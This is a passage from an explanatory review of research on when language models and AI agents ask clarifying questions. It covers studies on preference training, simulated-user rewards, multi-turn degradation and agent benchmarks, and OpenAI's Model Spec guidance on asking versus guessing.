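On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these things. In the English lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the chat version of GPT-3.5. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

The researchers also tested an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 on the emotional support conversations. It asked the person to say more in 29% of its messages, about as often as human supporters (28%), while the chat version did so in 11%. This suggests that training on dialogue did not make models ask such questions more often, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. Neither version asked for clarification in more than about one message in 800.

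Shaikh and colleagues concluded that training on people's preferences weakens these habits. Their test of an open model, Mistral, supports this only in part. After preference training, the model asked people to say more in 16% of messages, down from 20%, but asked for clarification in 0.9%, up from 0.5%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

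If labelers undervalue clarifying questions because they can't see the later turns, one remedy is to show them those turns. Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated users. They took short factual questions for which several people had found different correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. When the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied on behalf of each user, and the first model's training depended on how many users then got the answer they wanted. If a clarifying question and a direct answer satisfied the same number of users, they preferred the direct answer.

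They measured success with F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a model finds the expected answers and falls when it gives others. These are the results for three small open models on 1,960 test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after further training with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
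| Always asks, after further training on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, but it made Llama 3's questions slightly less useful. Training on later turns helped all three models. This supports Zhang and colleagues' speculative explanation, at least for choosing which question to ask.

Some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulation, however. Asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning. The simulated user already knew the right answer, which real users usually don't. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints.

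Deciding when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer matched people's judgments about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from choosing at random.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document or a program. They scored a reply m by simulating the conversation that might follow it:

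score(m) = E[R(h, m, f)]

Here h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation with a simulated user, and E is the average over such continuations. R rewards completing the user's task and being engaging, and penalizes length, so a pointless question lowers the score.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user never requested. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text split. Another language model rated the code as more helpful when it judged only the replies themselves, but the score that accounted for how the conversation might continue strongly favoured the question.

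Wu and colleagues reported an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the same small model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. On difficult mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Their test with people is more persuasive. In it, 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Asking can therefore save time overall, at least when someone starts with only a rough idea of what to write.

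### When a model guesses too early

A wrong guess would matter less if users could easily correct it, which was another reason for the chat format. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals at most one more fact in each later message.

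The right answer is five hours, since Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours. When the user adds that last fact, the model has to abandon its answer, but its mistaken working is already part of the conversation.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, the models performed 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from complete instructions and 46% from split ones. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions into pieces explains little of the loss.

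The models had become only a little less capable, with their best attempts at each task 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too soon, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on what they had already written. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

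GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77 when the user restated everything in a final message, but it scored 93 when it got the full instruction at the start. A user who notices that a long conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

Real users don't usually reveal facts one at a time, and Laban and colleagues acknowledged that testing models this way could seem adversarial. But when they tested two models with instructions split into fewer pieces, both became unreliable even with only two pieces. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, because they always eventually supplied every necessary fact.

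Later studies have refined these results. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split 750 questions for systems that look up documents before answering. In some cases, much of the loss came from rewording the question as a set of clues, before any second turn. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) had users change their minds during a conversation, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with a single request. GPT-5.5, which is much newer than the models Laban and colleagues tested, also did worse as the changes became more complex.

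Training can reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that recovered 75–100% of the performance lost when mathematics problems were split across messages, though the smallest model became worse at ordinary single requests. A model trained this way can make better use of facts that arrive late, but the user still has to think to supply them.

### What newer models do

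Models often fail to ask even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one meaning. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the same questions to answer, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. They asked even less when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

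The models were worse at recognising clear questions, which they often labelled ambiguous. Some of their apparent success at spotting ambiguity therefore came from a tendency to label questions ambiguous. The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers told them to answer the questions, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification.

More recent tests mostly concern agents. Guessing can waste more work here, because an agent may spend an hour acting on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool to question a simulated user. Across 100 sessions each, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none.

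When the first two did ask, they had already completed an average of 43% and 50% of their steps. In a separate experiment on other tasks, the researchers supplied the missing information at different points. When they told the agent what to produce after a tenth of its steps, it succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% when they never told it. Telling it halfway through raised the rate only to 44%. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but supplying it near the end produced worse results than never supplying it (25% compared with 33%). These rates come from small groups of tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

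Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that how often a model asks for clarification also depends on the program that connects it to its tools. They removed information from 48 computer tasks or made it vague, for instance by replacing a request to count the lines in a file with a request for "a suitable summary". They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in each of four such programs. In three of the programs, including OpenAI's Codex, agents asked in roughly a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6% of such runs. A low rate of asking is therefore not due only to how a company trained its model.

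Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated the benefit of a reply from how the same agents had done with complete instructions. When the instructions left out the goal, they estimated that a reply would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%.

Questions would have helped far less when the missing information was a rule, such as which files the agent was allowed to open. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks but broke the unstated rule so often that none of the runs counted as a success. Replies to the few questions they asked would have raised the success rate only to 3.2%. This is a harsh standard, because nothing in the request indicated that a rule existed, and a new employee might well make the same mistake.

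The best models can now ask clarifying questions quite reliably in some settings. In *NFTBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle digital collectibles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 tasks that called for a clarifying question. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded on six, although both models completed 194 of the 213 tasks overall. Ten of the 15 models solved at most three of a set of ten such tasks that the researchers constructed. With so few tasks, one or two lucky results could change a model's position, but the contrast with the overall scores is large.

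Getting better at other tasks doesn't seem to make models much better at asking clarifying questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning wrote better code when the requirements were complete, but their questions about incomplete requirements were hardly better.

### When a question isn't worth asking

A model that asked about every possible ambiguity would be tiring to use. More than half of the everyday search questions that Su and Cardie sampled had several meanings by their dataset's strict standard. A user who asks "Who played Annie?" may be happy with a short list of actresses and films, so the model doesn't need to ask which film they mean.

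Wu and colleagues' results show that a model can easily ask too many clarifying questions. They tested their trained model on a task outside its training, answering questions about a passage of text, and compared it with GPT-4o and the original Llama model.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Original Llama 3.1 | 16.3% | 9.6% |
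| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are unclear. If one question in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about five of the ambiguous questions and 25 of the clear ones in every 100. GPT-4o would ask about only one or two of the ambiguous questions and four of the clear ones, but it would guess at the meaning of the other eight or nine ambiguous questions.

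Participants in the writing study complained about unnecessary questions. One wrote that the assistant that had merely been told to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". People also took longer to finish with it than with the assistant that had no such instruction. One person who used CollabLLM also had to repeat information they had already given.

OpenAI has tried to balance these drawbacks in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed models to ask when a user's request was materially unclear, but generally not when a program rather than a person would read the reply. In revisions in 2025, it gave more weight to the consequences of being wrong. For a simple request, the model should usually give its best answer, and it can state its assumption or add a question at the end. For a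 complex task where a mistake would be serious, it should normally ask about the main uncertainties first. It should also look up what it can before asking the user.

This is close to the rule in the illustration above, which is to ask a question when the expected harm from guessing is greater than the harm from the delay. For a short factual reply, giving a best answer and adding a question is often a good compromise. This is riskier in a long task, since Laban and colleagues found that models keep relying on their early attempts.

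In February 2025, OpenAI added a deep research tool to ChatGPT that reads web pages and writes a report. Because this takes about five to 30 minutes, ChatGPT asked the user a few questions before it began. It might ask someone who wanted a comparison of electric cars for their budget and country. When OpenAI later offered the same research models to developers, it left this step out and expected them to send complete instructions or add the questioning step themselves.

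### What usage data can and can't measure

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the largest published study of ChatGPT's use, doesn't show how often the model asks clarifying questions. Chatterji and colleagues sorted users' messages by purpose. In their full sample, from May 2024 to June 2025, about 49% sought information or advice, 40% requested output such as an email or code, and 11% did neither. They labeled the first group "asking", meaning questions from users rather than from ChatGPT.

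The researchers also used a person's next message to estimate whether the previous reply had satisfied them, which is possible only when the person continues the conversation. They didn't report how many of those messages were follow-up questions or how many answered a question from ChatGPT, so their figures can't be used to test either of Schulman's reasons for chat.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models behaved as assistants, using conversation logs that included Microsoft's Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up with a request for more information. When the two sides failed to establish early on what they meant, the conversation was more likely to break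 down later.
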